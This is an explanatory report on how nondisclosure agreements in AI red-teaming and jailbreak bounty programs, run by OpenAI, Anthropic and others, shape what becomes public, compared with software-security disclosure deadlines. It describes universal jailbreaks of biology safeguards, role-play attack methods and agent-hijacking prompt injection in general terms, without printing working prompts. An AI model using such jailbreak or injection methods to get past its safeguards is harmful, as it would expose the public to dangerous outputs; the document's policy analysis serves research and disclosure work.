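# Confidentiality terms in AI red-teaming programs and the public record of model flaws

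## How red-teaming findings reach the public, or do not

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI model or its safeguards fail, to find weaknesses. The term comes from military and computer-security work, where a team attacks its own side's plans or systems before a real opponent does. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have staff who do this and also bring in outsiders, from individual scientists to specialist testing organisations. The outsiders usually work under confidentiality terms, which are contract clauses that specify what a tester may not disclose, to whom and for how long. A contract made up of such clauses is called a nondisclosure agreement (NDA).

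When a tester under an NDA reports a weakness to the developer, whether anyone else learns of it depends on who holds the right to publish, which is usually the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a field in which developers largely control what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees.

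### What a red-teamer does, and what counts as a flaw

Most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps, according to *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. The paper draws on 26 interviews and three public testing events. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the results to fix the model and test later ones. Testers mainly draw out this behaviour by typing a prompt, reading the answer and rewording the prompt, sometimes with software that writes the variations. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

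Singh and colleagues think the practice has narrowed too far, because military and security red teams also examine the organisation around a system. The narrow version still produces a neat record. According to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), OpenAI has its testers document each finding, usually in a set format. The record commonly includes the prompt and the model's output, the category of problem, a risk level, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Much of what an outsider would want to know about a finding may therefore be written down from the start.

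The developer, rather than the tester, makes the final judgment about a finding. Ahmad and colleagues write that after a round of testing, the developer has to determine which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, staff decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

The definition of a flaw also depends on policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system. A flaw can exist without anyone having been harmed. A chatbot that gives personal tax advice has a flaw if its developer has ruled out such advice, but may have none if the developer sells it as a tax adviser. Because the definition includes implicit policies, outsiders have some room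 to argue that a developer should have had a policy and did not.

An incident, in the same scheme, is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. A tester who gets a model to give dangerous instructions during an exercise has found a flaw, which leads to an incident if a criminal later uses the same trick to hurt someone. Good red-teaming finds flaws before they lead to incidents, so a register of incidents will tend to miss what red-teamers find.

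Usage is less settled for "hazard" and "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues define both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and say that safety engineers use "hazard" while security specialists use "vulnerability". In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues tie "vulnerability" to a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit. "Flaw" covers all of these meanings, including failures that involve no attacker.

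### Four kinds of tester

What a tester can publish depends a good deal on who pays and on what the tester has signed.

| Tester | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted expert | The developer, for time or tasks | The developer, through an NDA |
| Bounty participant | The developer, for each accepted finding | The developer, through the program's rules and often an NDA |
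| Outside evaluator | The developer, a government or a donor | Developer and evaluator, in proportions that their agreement fixes |
| Independent researcher with no contract | A university, a grant or nobody | The researcher, within the limits of law and the product's terms of service |

A contracted expert, such as a virologist hired for a few weeks before a launch, can see more than any customer will. Ahmad and colleagues describe giving testers early versions of a model with none, some or all of its safeguards, and these versions can differ a lot from the product that ships. A developer therefore has ordinary commercial reasons to keep the work confidential, in addition to any safety reasons.

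Bounties come from software security, where companies pay outsiders who report bugs. Some programs take reports from anyone. A private bounty is open only to accepted testers, pays for findings and keeps them confidential. OpenAI (2026), for instance, offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards and requires accepted applicants to sign an NDA. A universal jailbreak is one prompt or method that gets past a model's safeguards on every question in a set, which makes it much more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single question.

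An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. METR and Apollo Research, for example, have both published assessments of OpenAI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes evaluating systems and practices against standards from verifying developers' claims, and bases both on deep access to non-public information. Only the developer can grant that access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on results. An evaluator that hopes to work with the developer again still has a reason to soften a finding, a risk that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) identifies.

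Independent researchers usually work from ordinary customer accounts, whose terms of service often forbid the kind of testing they want to do. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered such researchers comprehensive protection. It also reported that companies often block safety research, in some cases by suspending people who report flaws. It proposes a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or suspend people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules.

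Longpre and colleagues sort testing into in-house, contracted and independent. An outside evaluator under an NDA fits this scheme poorly, because it is an independent organisation but its contract limits what it can publish. For readers of its report, the contract probably matters more than the organisation's independence.

### One finding, five routes

In a hypothetical case, a tester writes a single prompt that gets a model to answer ten questions about dangerous biology, all of which the safeguards should block. The tester runs the prompt ten times, and the model answers every question in seven of the runs. How widely this finding becomes known depends heavily on what kind of tester made it.

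A finding may appear in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The tester files the prompt, engineers reproduce the result and adjust the safeguard, and a staff member drafts the card. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a developer might choose to disclose which versions people tested and when, the categories of testing, the testers' backgrounds, and "select examples" that influenced decisions. OpenAI, for example, used a system card to report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature had found the model unintentionally imitating the user's voice. The developer decides what to include, and no outsider can overrule that choice. The card may give the biology prompt its own sentence, count it only in a percentage, or leave it out. A contracted expert who notices the omission may well breach the NDA by pointing it out.

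Suppose instead that an outside evaluator found the prompt and wants to describe it in a report. The developer will usually see the draft first, and their agreement determines what it can do. Publication approval lets the developer block or change the text, while publication notice only lets it read the text before it appears and object. OpenAI, for example, reviews and approves its assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. If the developer removes something, the evaluator may be free to issue a redaction statement, which tells readers whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. A developer can also keep a finding from the public before there is a draft, since an evaluator who lacks the access to run a test has no result to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns against excessive developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records.

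Evaluators also choose to withhold some material themselves, often with good reason. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises them to withhold from the public anything that would help a malicious actor repeat a jailbreak, and to send the method securely to the developer or a suitable government body. Under that advice, the public would learn that the biology jailbreak exists but would not see the prompt.

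Testers can still publish a lot. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the testing organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four named models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That finding shows how common such flaws were at the time but, unlike FAR.AI's results, it does not help a reader choose between two products.

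The third route to the public is the tester's own paper, and the rules for publishing one differ among the four kinds of tester. Contracted experts and participants in private bounties need the developer's permission. The NDA in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), for example, covers all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Outside evaluators must get the developer's approval or give it notice. Independent researchers can publish without permission, though the developer can suspend their accounts partway through the experiments or threaten legal action. Many security researchers follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers may also withhold the prompt itself, since publishing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, a danger Ahmad and colleagues class under "information hazards".

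A fourth route is a shared database, such as the AI Incident Database or the AI Vulnerability Database, which takes reports about any company's systems. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels, some run by developers and some by databases or security agencies, and found that 9 allow public disclosure, 8 coordinate with other organisations and only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous. An NDA can stop the tester from submitting a report. Even if it doesn't, the people who run the channel can reject the report as out of scope. For example, a channel that takes only incidents would not accept the biology prompt, because it has hurt nobody. The developer is free to submit the finding itself, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

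Some findings are never published, and this can happen without anyone suppressing them. An engineer patches the safeguard and closes the ticket, whoever writes the system card has other things to cover, and the tester, still under the NDA, moves on to the next job. Organizations other than developers can also hold findings back. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, around 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break leading AI systems in a two-day exercise run by a US government standards agency and the company Humane Intelligence. The agency had not published the study when the article appeared.

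### What a useful public entry contains

A public entry can be useful without any of the detail that makes a jailbreak dangerous. For the biology prompt, six items would do most of the work:

- Model and version, plus the way the tester reached it. "Claude" could mean any of several models and modes, on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need such details to fix a flaw, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.
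- Type of flaw. Here it is a universal jailbreak of biology safeguards, which calls for a different response from, say, a leak of private data.
- Severity, with the scale and the name of whoever did the rating. "High" from the developer and "high" from an evaluator may be different judgements.
- Success rate, with the number of attempts. ISED gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 tasks out of 100, for which the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. By the same arithmetic, seven successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. The tester has shown that the prompt works often, and not much more than that.
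- Date found. Next to the release date, it shows whether customers were ever exposed.
- Fix status: open, partly fixed or fixed, and who checked. A patch that blocks one wording may let a paraphrase through.

ISED also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. One line stating the type of tester and the source of funding would be enough.

Different readers would use different parts of the entry. A hospital that has built a service on the model needs the version and fix status to know whether its own copy is still vulnerable. Researchers need dates and success rates to tell whether safeguards are improving or testers are looking less hard. A regulator needs information to check the developer's account against, and would often need more than the public gets. Kalkar and colleagues would give the relevant regulator or court access to the full report wherever a finding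 calls for corrective action.

A jailbreak prompt that works on one developer's model may also work on its rivals' models. Rivals need the prompt itself to find out, but it is the one thing a public entry should leave out. ISED would let evaluators share jailbreak methods with trustworthy parties that have an established role in making the system safer. Its examples are the system's own developer and government institutes, and it does not mention competitors.

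## Reading the confidentiality terms of a red-teaming contract or private bounty

Someone who joins a private bounty usually agrees to both an NDA and a program policy, in which the developer sets out what to test and what it will pay for. Many developers also use a bounty platform, such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which handles reports for many clients and has its own rules. A contracted expert may have only an NDA and a work agreement. Outsiders can often read the policy and the platform's rules but rarely the NDA, so anyone judging another person's terms has to infer some of them. A tester can and should ask to see the NDA before accepting a place.

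Seven questions cover most of what matters in these documents:

1. Which documents apply, and which one prevails if they conflict?
2. What do they cover: the engagement itself, the prompts, the model's outputs, the findings, the messages with the developer?
3. How long does the duty last?
4. What do they exempt, and whom may the tester still tell?
5. Who owns the findings?
6. Does payment depend on silence?
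7. What happens after a fix, or after the developer refuses to make one?

Researchers can easily overlook which document takes precedence. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, which the company revised in July 2026, researchers can sometimes publish without the client's consent, but a program's own policy may override those standards. Someone who reads only the standards could therefore assume a right to publish that the program's policy has removed.

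### What the terms cover, and for how long

A narrow clause would cover only the technical details of a flaw that the developer has not yet fixed. Platform terms cover much more. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), by an unnamed researcher who takes part in bounties on five platforms, compares their public terms as of March 2026. The terms apply to software bounties in general, but AI developers use some of the same platforms. Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's public bounties, treats every submission as confidential unless the program's brief says otherwise. It can also penalise a researcher for revealing that a private program exists. YesWeHack, a French platform, requires researchers to keep information confidential even if nobody has marked it so.

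The confidentiality duty often covers reports that the client has rejected. In Bugcrowd's private programs, this includes duplicates, out-of-scope reports and reports marked "Not Applicable". This matters more for AI models than for most software, because the developer's own policy helps define what counts as a flaw. If a tester reports that a chatbot coaches people on getting past a lender's fraud checks, and the developer replies that its policy permits the answer, terms like Bugcrowd's would still bar the tester from asking anyone outside whether that decision is reasonable.

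The contract should state separately whether a tester may publish the model's outputs. If the tester may describe a finding but not show the outputs, readers learn that a safeguard failed but can't judge how badly. A clause that covers findings in general probably also covers a failure to find anything, which would stop a tester from reporting, for example, three weeks of unsuccessful attacks on a safeguard. That result would be useful to the safeguard's users.

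Four of binreaper's five platforms set no end date for the duty of confidentiality, and under HackerOne's code of conduct it continues after a researcher leaves. At the fifth, the Dutch platform Zerocopter, the duty lasts for five years after the agreement ends. OpenAI's biology bounties moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in about ten months, so a tester who could speak only after five years would probably be describing a product that hardly anyone still used. An account of how the developer handled the report would stay useful for longer.

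A deletion clause is also worth looking for. YesWeHack requires researchers to delete the client's information when a program ends, including their own reports. An expiry date on confidentiality is much less useful to a tester who has had to delete the evidence.

### Exemptions and ownership

Ordinary business NDAs commonly exempt information that is already public, that the signer already knew, or that a court orders the signer to hand over. The exemption for prior knowledge is hard to apply to red-teamers because they reuse methods across jobs. Someone who spends a year studying attacks that hide a request inside a role-play, then wins a bounty with one, needs to know whether the contract covers only the winning prompt or the whole method. If it covers the method, it could prevent them from publishing research they began before the bounty.

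Another exemption to look for is permission to report similar flaws to other developers. In the May 2026 policy for its public security bounty, Anthropic tells researchers that they are free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organisations and that it will never try to restrict this. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company. Both policies cover flaws in websites, infrastructure and code but exclude jailbreaks, although the exemption would be at least as useful for jailbreaks that also work on rivals' models.

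Testers may also want to talk to a regulator, a lawyer or an employer. The law protects some of these conversations regardless of the contract, but a written exemption means the tester doesn't have to find out which ones.

Programs differ widely on who owns a researcher's findings. Under Bugcrowd's standard terms, as binreaper quotes them, researchers assign all their "Testing Results" to Bugcrowd. On YesWeHack, the client owns a report once they pay for it. Anthropic's security bounty policy contains no transfer of ownership, but the researcher grants Anthropic full rights to use the report to address vulnerabilities, which includes sharing details with third parties.

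Keeping ownership of a report does not by itself give a researcher the right to publish it. Researchers on the Belgian platform Intigriti own their reports, but need written approval from both Intigriti and the client before revealing even a title. Giving up ownership may matter more once confidentiality ends, because a tester who no longer owns the report might still need permission to reprint it.

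### Whether payment depends on silence

A developer that pays by the hour normally owes testers for the work they have done. Bounty hunters are in a weaker position. On binreaper, the consequences of unauthorised disclosure include loss of all rewards, bans and possible legal action. Bugcrowd gives researchers four penalty points for unauthorised disclosure, enough for a temporary suspension. A fifth point means a ban, and four-point offences never expire. Intigriti researchers are liable for any damages from a breach.

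According to binreaper, turning down the reward doesn't free a tester to publish, because a researcher can't withdraw a report after submitting it and the duty of confidentiality stays with the report. A tester who wants to publish therefore has to decide whether to submit before knowing how the developer will respond.

Testers should also be careful about naming a publication date. Coordinated disclosure often comes with a deadline, such as 90 days, but Bugcrowd gives three penalty points for a "Disclosure Threat". Anthropic offers its safe harbour only for disclosures made to it without conditions, and OpenAI requires people who report security incidents to share the information "unconditionally". A deadline might count as a condition under a strict reading. Anthropic's 2025 policy asks reporters to include any plans for public disclosure, so having a plan is evidently acceptable there.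 It would be sensible to ask other programs before naming a date.

Confidentiality can even affect how serious a flaw appears. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. One of its four components is discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on this component, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is sound, since attackers can't use a technique they don't have. But the same jailbreak could rate lower while its finder keeps it confidential than after publication, so a "low" or "medium" rating in a public record may partly reflect an NDA. The draft does not tie the scale to rewards. If a program did, testers would want to know when it finalizes the score.

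### After a fix, or a refusal to fix

How the developer closes a report can affect whether it becomes public. HackerOne lets its clients choose among three disclosure settings. Under the default, a report the client marks "Resolved" becomes public within 30 days if neither side objects, while a report closed in any other way, such as "Informative", needs both sides' agreement. Under the mutual-agreement setting, the client must approve every publication. The third setting turns off disclosure for all reports.

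As a last resort, HackerOne also lets a researcher publish if a client has not responded to a formal request for 180 days and the researcher has followed up at least once every 30 days, unless the program's policy forbids it. The previous version, which binreaper quotes, applied when a client was "unable or unwilling" to give a timeline. The new wording looks narrower, because a client that refuses within the 180 days has responded, which leaves the researcher no further recourse.

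This is little help in a private program, where HackerOne applies strict non-disclosure by default and advises researchers who intend any public disclosure not to take part. According to HackerOne's help pages, "full" disclosure in a private program makes a report visible to the other participants in that program. Researchers who read that a private program allows full disclosure should therefore check who would be able to see the report.

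It is hard to say when a developer has fixed a jailbreak. An engineer can usually show that a code change has removed a bug, but a new safeguard may stop one prompt and miss its paraphrases. The developer may also retire the model without ever fixing the flaw. If the contract lets the tester publish "after remediation", the developer decides when, or whether, that happens, whereas a calendar date leaves much less room for dispute.

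### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI invited outside experts to join the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, so that it would not have to recruit new ones before each major launch. It wanted specialists in fields from chemistry to child safety, and asked for as little as five hours a year. The public terms date from that call, which closed on 1 December 2023, and OpenAI's current contracts may differ.

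They answer some of the seven questions. Members of the network work under an NDA, and OpenAI warned applicants that projects may remain confidential "for an indefinite period". OpenAI pays members for their time on a project, whether or not they find anything. In the call, OpenAI did not address ownership or what a member may do if the company declines to act on a finding.

OpenAI told applicants that membership would not restrict them from publishing their own research, and it planned for members to discuss general red-teaming practices and findings with one another outside commissioned projects. But it can be hard to tell where a member's own research begins. A psychologist might test an unreleased model's powers of persuasion for OpenAI, notice something odd, and design a university study of the same behaviour after the model's release. She would be using public access and her own methods,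 but the idea came from confidential work. The public wording doesn't settle whether she could publish, and she would do well to get an answer in writing before starting the study.

OpenAI softened the news about the NDA by adding that it has "historically published many" of its red-teaming findings in system cards and blog posts. This statement describes past practice and doesn't commit the company to publishing future findings. OpenAI also gives no total, so a reader can't tell whether it published most of the findings or a small part of them. OpenAI chose the wording and timing of what it did publish. Such publication may be enough for a tester who mainly wants the problem known and fixed, but it doesn't help one who thinks OpenAI has underrated the problem.

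### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI's bounties for biology jailbreaks are better documented, because the company has announced each round publicly. In *Agent bio bug bounty* (17 July 2025), it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. A single prompt had to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

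Applications for the next round opened on 25 August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the ten questions and both prizes, and added that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation. In April 2026 the company opened a round on GPT-5.5 in its Codex desktop application. It cut the questions to five, all on biology, and kept the $25,000 prize but no longer listed the $10,000 one. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

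On all three pages OpenAI described the confidentiality terms in the same sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA."

The sentence is broad. "All prompts" includes the ones that failed. "Completions" are the model's outputs, so participants can't show what the model wrote or, presumably, its refusals. "Findings" would include the finding that the safeguards held. "Communications" covers messages in which OpenAI rejects a claim for the prize or explains why it won't change something, so a tester could not quote them to dispute the decision publicly. The list doesn't mention the engagement itself, so it is unclear whether participants may say they took part, although OpenAI advertised the program openly.

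The sentence leaves several of the seven questions unanswered. It does not mention a time limit, an exemption, ownership of the prompts, or a right to publish after a fix. Taken literally, it would stop a winner from sending the prompt to Google or Anthropic to test on their own models, though the NDA itself may contain an exception for this.

Everyone admitted to the program must sign the confidentiality terms, but only those who succeed are paid. A participant who works for weeks and wins nothing has the same duty of silence as one who wins the $25,000.

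On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.5 stayed in scope until testing ended on 27 July, after which only GPT-5.6 qualified. The announcement mentions a "predefined biosafety challenge" but doesn't give the number of questions. OpenAI also left out the sentence about prompts and completions, writing only that accepted applicants "will sign a NDA".

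The sentence may be missing because OpenAI changed the NDA, or just because someone wrote a shorter page. The second seems more likely, since OpenAI presented the program as a development of the old one and told past applicants that they need not reapply. Still, applicants now learn less from the announcement about what signing involves than applicants did in April. The NDA's duration also matters more now that the program is ongoing. If the NDA lasts until the program ends, participants in the earlier rounds could at least have pointed to a closing date, which an ongoing program lacks.

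People who want to be paid for an OpenAI jailbreak without signing an NDA have few options. In March 2026 the company launched a public Safety Bug Bounty, which covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. OpenAI (2026) excluded jailbreaks from the program and pointed interested researchers to its private campaigns.

OpenAI treats software flaws differently. Under its policy on CVEs, the catalogue numbers for publicly known software vulnerabilities, it lists confirmed entries on a public page and credits the reporter by name on request. A researcher who finds a hole in OpenAI's software may therefore receive public credit, while one who defeats its biology safeguards may not be allowed to mention it. Safety explains part of the difference, but it justifies withholding the prompt much more than withholding the fact that someone found one.

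### Anthropic's and Google's programs

Bounties for jailbreaks are fairly new, and few companies have offered them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic as having a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI launched its first biology bounty that month. Meta restricted its program to privacy and security issues, and the institute found no program at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

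Anthropic has also raised its rewards. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard that Anthropic had not yet released. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000. Both programs were invitation-only and ran through HackerOne. Neither announcement gives disclosure terms, though Anthropic promised detailed instructions to the people it selected. A 2026 forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, puts the current maximum at $35,000 and reports that participants must sign an NDA. HackerOne's default for private programs also favors confidentiality.

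The table sets these programs beside OpenAI's.

| Program | Who can take part | Jailbreaks | What the company has announced about disclosure | What the announcement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | Universal biology jailbreaks | Participants sign an NDA | The NDA itself, including its scope, length and exemptions |
| Anthropic universal jailbreak bounty, May 2025 | Invited testers | Universal jailbreaks on weapons topics | Nothing | All disclosure terms, including any NDA |
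| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program, 2026 | Security researchers | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Nothing | All disclosure terms |
| Anthropic security bounty, May 2026 | Researchers who follow the policy | Out of scope | No disclosure before Anthropic's written confirmation | Any deadline for that confirmation |

The security bounty is the only one of the four with a disclosure clause that outsiders can examine. Anthropic writes that it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else until they have its written confirmation. It does not spell out what it would be confirming and sets no deadline for its reply, so a researcher who hears nothing could wait indefinitely. Although Anthropic describes the clause as a matter of timing, in practice it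 works as a requirement for approval to publish for as long as Anthropic stays silent. HackerOne's standards, which the policy tells researchers to follow, might offer a way out after 180 days, but a program's own policy takes precedence over those standards.

Google's bounties do not reward jailbreaks, in which someone gets a model to produce content that breaks the company's policies. The Future of Life Institute recorded this exclusion in 2025, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes it again in 2026. Google does pay for attacks that affect security, and SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for those that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Someone who jailbreaks Gemini therefore gets no money from the bounty, but also does not have to sign an NDA for a private jailbreak bounty.

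### Testers who have met the limits

Testers' own accounts of these limits are hard to find, partly because the limits apply to the accounts too. For example, the researcher behind binreaper, who takes part in programs on all five of the platforms under discussion, argues at length that developers can bury valid reports permanently. But the article contains no example of a buried report, and its author states that it reveals no confidential vulnerability information and identifies no specific program. Readers can check the quoted clauses, but they have to trust the author that developers use them to bury reports.

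A better-documented case involves confidentiality about flaws found using a model, rather than flaws in the model itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to look for vulnerabilities in important software. The original terms required partners to keep their findings inside the program, which hindered them from warning organisations outside Glasswing that were affected by the same vulnerabilities.

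Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026. According to Quartz (2026), partners may now disclose that they take part and may share findings, tools and code at their discretion if they follow responsible-disclosure standards. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists government agencies, open-source maintainers and journalists among those they can tell. It also reports that lawmakers in Washington had raised concerns that limits on disclosure could hinder wider defensive work.

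The episode shows that a developer can loosen confidentiality terms fairly quickly, even after people have signed them. But the partners were fairly influential organisations, and the restrictions had drawn attention in Congress. An individual asked to sign an NDA for a biology bounty has much less bargaining power, and would do better to ask for the exemption before signing.

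## Comparing AI terms with disclosure rules in software security

When Anthropic loosened the Glasswing terms, it could refer its partners to responsible-disclosure standards because software security already had them. Researchers and vendors have argued for about thirty years over how long someone who finds a flaw should keep it private, and the best-known rules that resulted set dates for disclosure. None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's jailbreak bounty announcements gives a date after which a tester may publish.

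### From report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made image file lets an attacker take over a phone. She reports the bug to the vendor and says when she intends to publish. The vendor acknowledges the report, reproduces the bug and ships a fix. The bug gets a public identifier, and the vendor or the researcher publishes an advisory with the affected versions and instructions for users.

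If the vendor doesn't answer, or the bug affects several vendors, a researcher who finds a software bug can ask a coordinator to step in, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to contact the vendor. They turn down some valid reports because the bug is minor or they lack the time. When they accept a case, they start planning an advisory, which CERT/CC calls a Vulnerability Note.

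The public identifier is usually a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2020-27930. It consists of a year and a serial number, and it lets people confirm that they are discussing the same bug. A hospital can match the number in an advisory against a list of bugs in its own software, and two researchers can discover that they found the same thing. The number itself does not include a severity rating or a fix. The CVE record also feeds into the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue.

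CVE Numbering Authorities, many of which are vendors, assign CVE numbers. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor with this status gets the first chance to number a bug in its own product. If the vendor declines, CERT/CC assigns the number and sends it to the CVE list, even if CERT/CC never publishes a note on the case. A vendor therefore can't keep an eligible bug off the list by refusing to number it in cases that CERT/CC coordinates.

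### The deadlines at CERT/CC and Project Zero

CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using the bug, and later if the fix means changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It tells vendors its publication plans beforehand and posts their statements even when the vendors disagree with its assessment. It does not promise to publish every report.

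Google's Project Zero team looks for bugs in widely used software, including other companies' products. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days to release a patch, and users then have 30 days to install it before the team publishes the details.

| What the vendor does | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Ships a patch on day 47 | Day 77 |
| Ships a patch on day 83 | Day 113 |
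| Misses day 90, but promises a patch by day 104 and delivers it | Day 120 |
| Has no patch by day 90, and none due within two weeks | Day 90 |
| Has no patch after a week for a bug that attackers already use | Day 7 |
| Declines to fix the bug | After the refusal |

Most vendors meet the 90-day deadline. In an FAQ last updated in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) counted 2,131 reports with that deadline, of which it had disclosed 95 before users could get a patch. Google had extended the deadline only 10 times. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws that stayed confidential for 216 days.

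Project Zero's rule for bugs that a vendor declines to fix, in the last row of the table, is the furthest from bounty practice. Project Zero opens the report to the public, labels it "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's answer. It reasons that a bug the vendor doesn't regard as a security problem needs no security embargo, and it thinks vendors have become more careful about rejecting reports as a result. On HackerOne, a client that closes a report as "Informative" can then veto its publication.

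Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of filing it. The notice gives the vendor, product, filing date and deadline, but no technical detail. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that a component maker often has a fix long before the companies that build on the component pass it on to users. An early notice tells those companies that a flaw has been reported. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports within their deadline and six past it. Five of the six concerned Google's own Android or Pixel phones, and the oldest dated from 17 March.

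### Full, coordinated and no disclosure

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw without waiting for the vendor. Its supporters argued that vendors would not fix their software unless someone embarrassed them, as Albert recounts in *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk on bounty platforms. Vendors answered that attackers would use the details before a patch was ready. Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. Under nondisclosure, the vendor decides whether the public ever learns about the flaw.

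"Coordinated" disclosure can mean either that the researcher sets a deadline that applies even if the vendor does nothing, or that the vendor sets the date. Google Project Zero reports that its researchers had tried the vendor-timed kind for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. This is the team's own account of why it changed its policy, so it may be one-sided, but the team had little reason to invent these problems.

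Schneier (2025), in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, argues that coordination became possible only because full disclosure was the norm, and that it works only as long as full disclosure remains the threat. If he is right, testers' freedom to publish matters a great deal. A tester who has signed an NDA covering all findings cannot threaten full disclosure, and Bugcrowd gives penalty points to testers who try.

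Secrecy also depends on nobody else finding the flaw. Project Zero says attackers find the same bugs as researchers often enough that it plans for this, though it usually can't tell when it has happened. CERT/CC says researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must go public to force a fix.

The serious objection to disclosure deadlines is that publishing an unfixed bug can expose people who have no way to protect themselves. Project Zero answers that disclosing unfixed bugs after its deadline makes little difference to attackers in the short term. A typical report covers only one of several bugs needed for an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have done it without the report. That seems plausible for the bugs Project Zero studies. But the team also says that opportunistic attackers prefer to wait for bugs that take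 little extra work to exploit, such as design flaws, and jailbreaks are more like those bugs.

### Whether disclosure makes vendors faster

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested the incentive argument statistically. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a site that carried vulnerability reports, and measured how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release a patch. They used a hazard model, which estimates how likely an event is at each moment if it hasn't happened yet. After disclosure, the likelihood of a patch at any given moment rose by nearly two and a half times.

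If a hypothetical vendor has a steady 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch for a bug on any given day, half of its bugs will still be open after about 69 days. Multiplying the daily chance by 2.5 shortens this to about 28 days. Real vendors don't have a steady daily chance, so the example shows only roughly what the estimate means.

The study also found that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones, and that vendors responded faster to severe vulnerabilities. Vendors were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT had not disclosed, so patching speed may depend on who discloses a vulnerability as well as on whether anyone does. Results from another public data set were consistent with the main finding.

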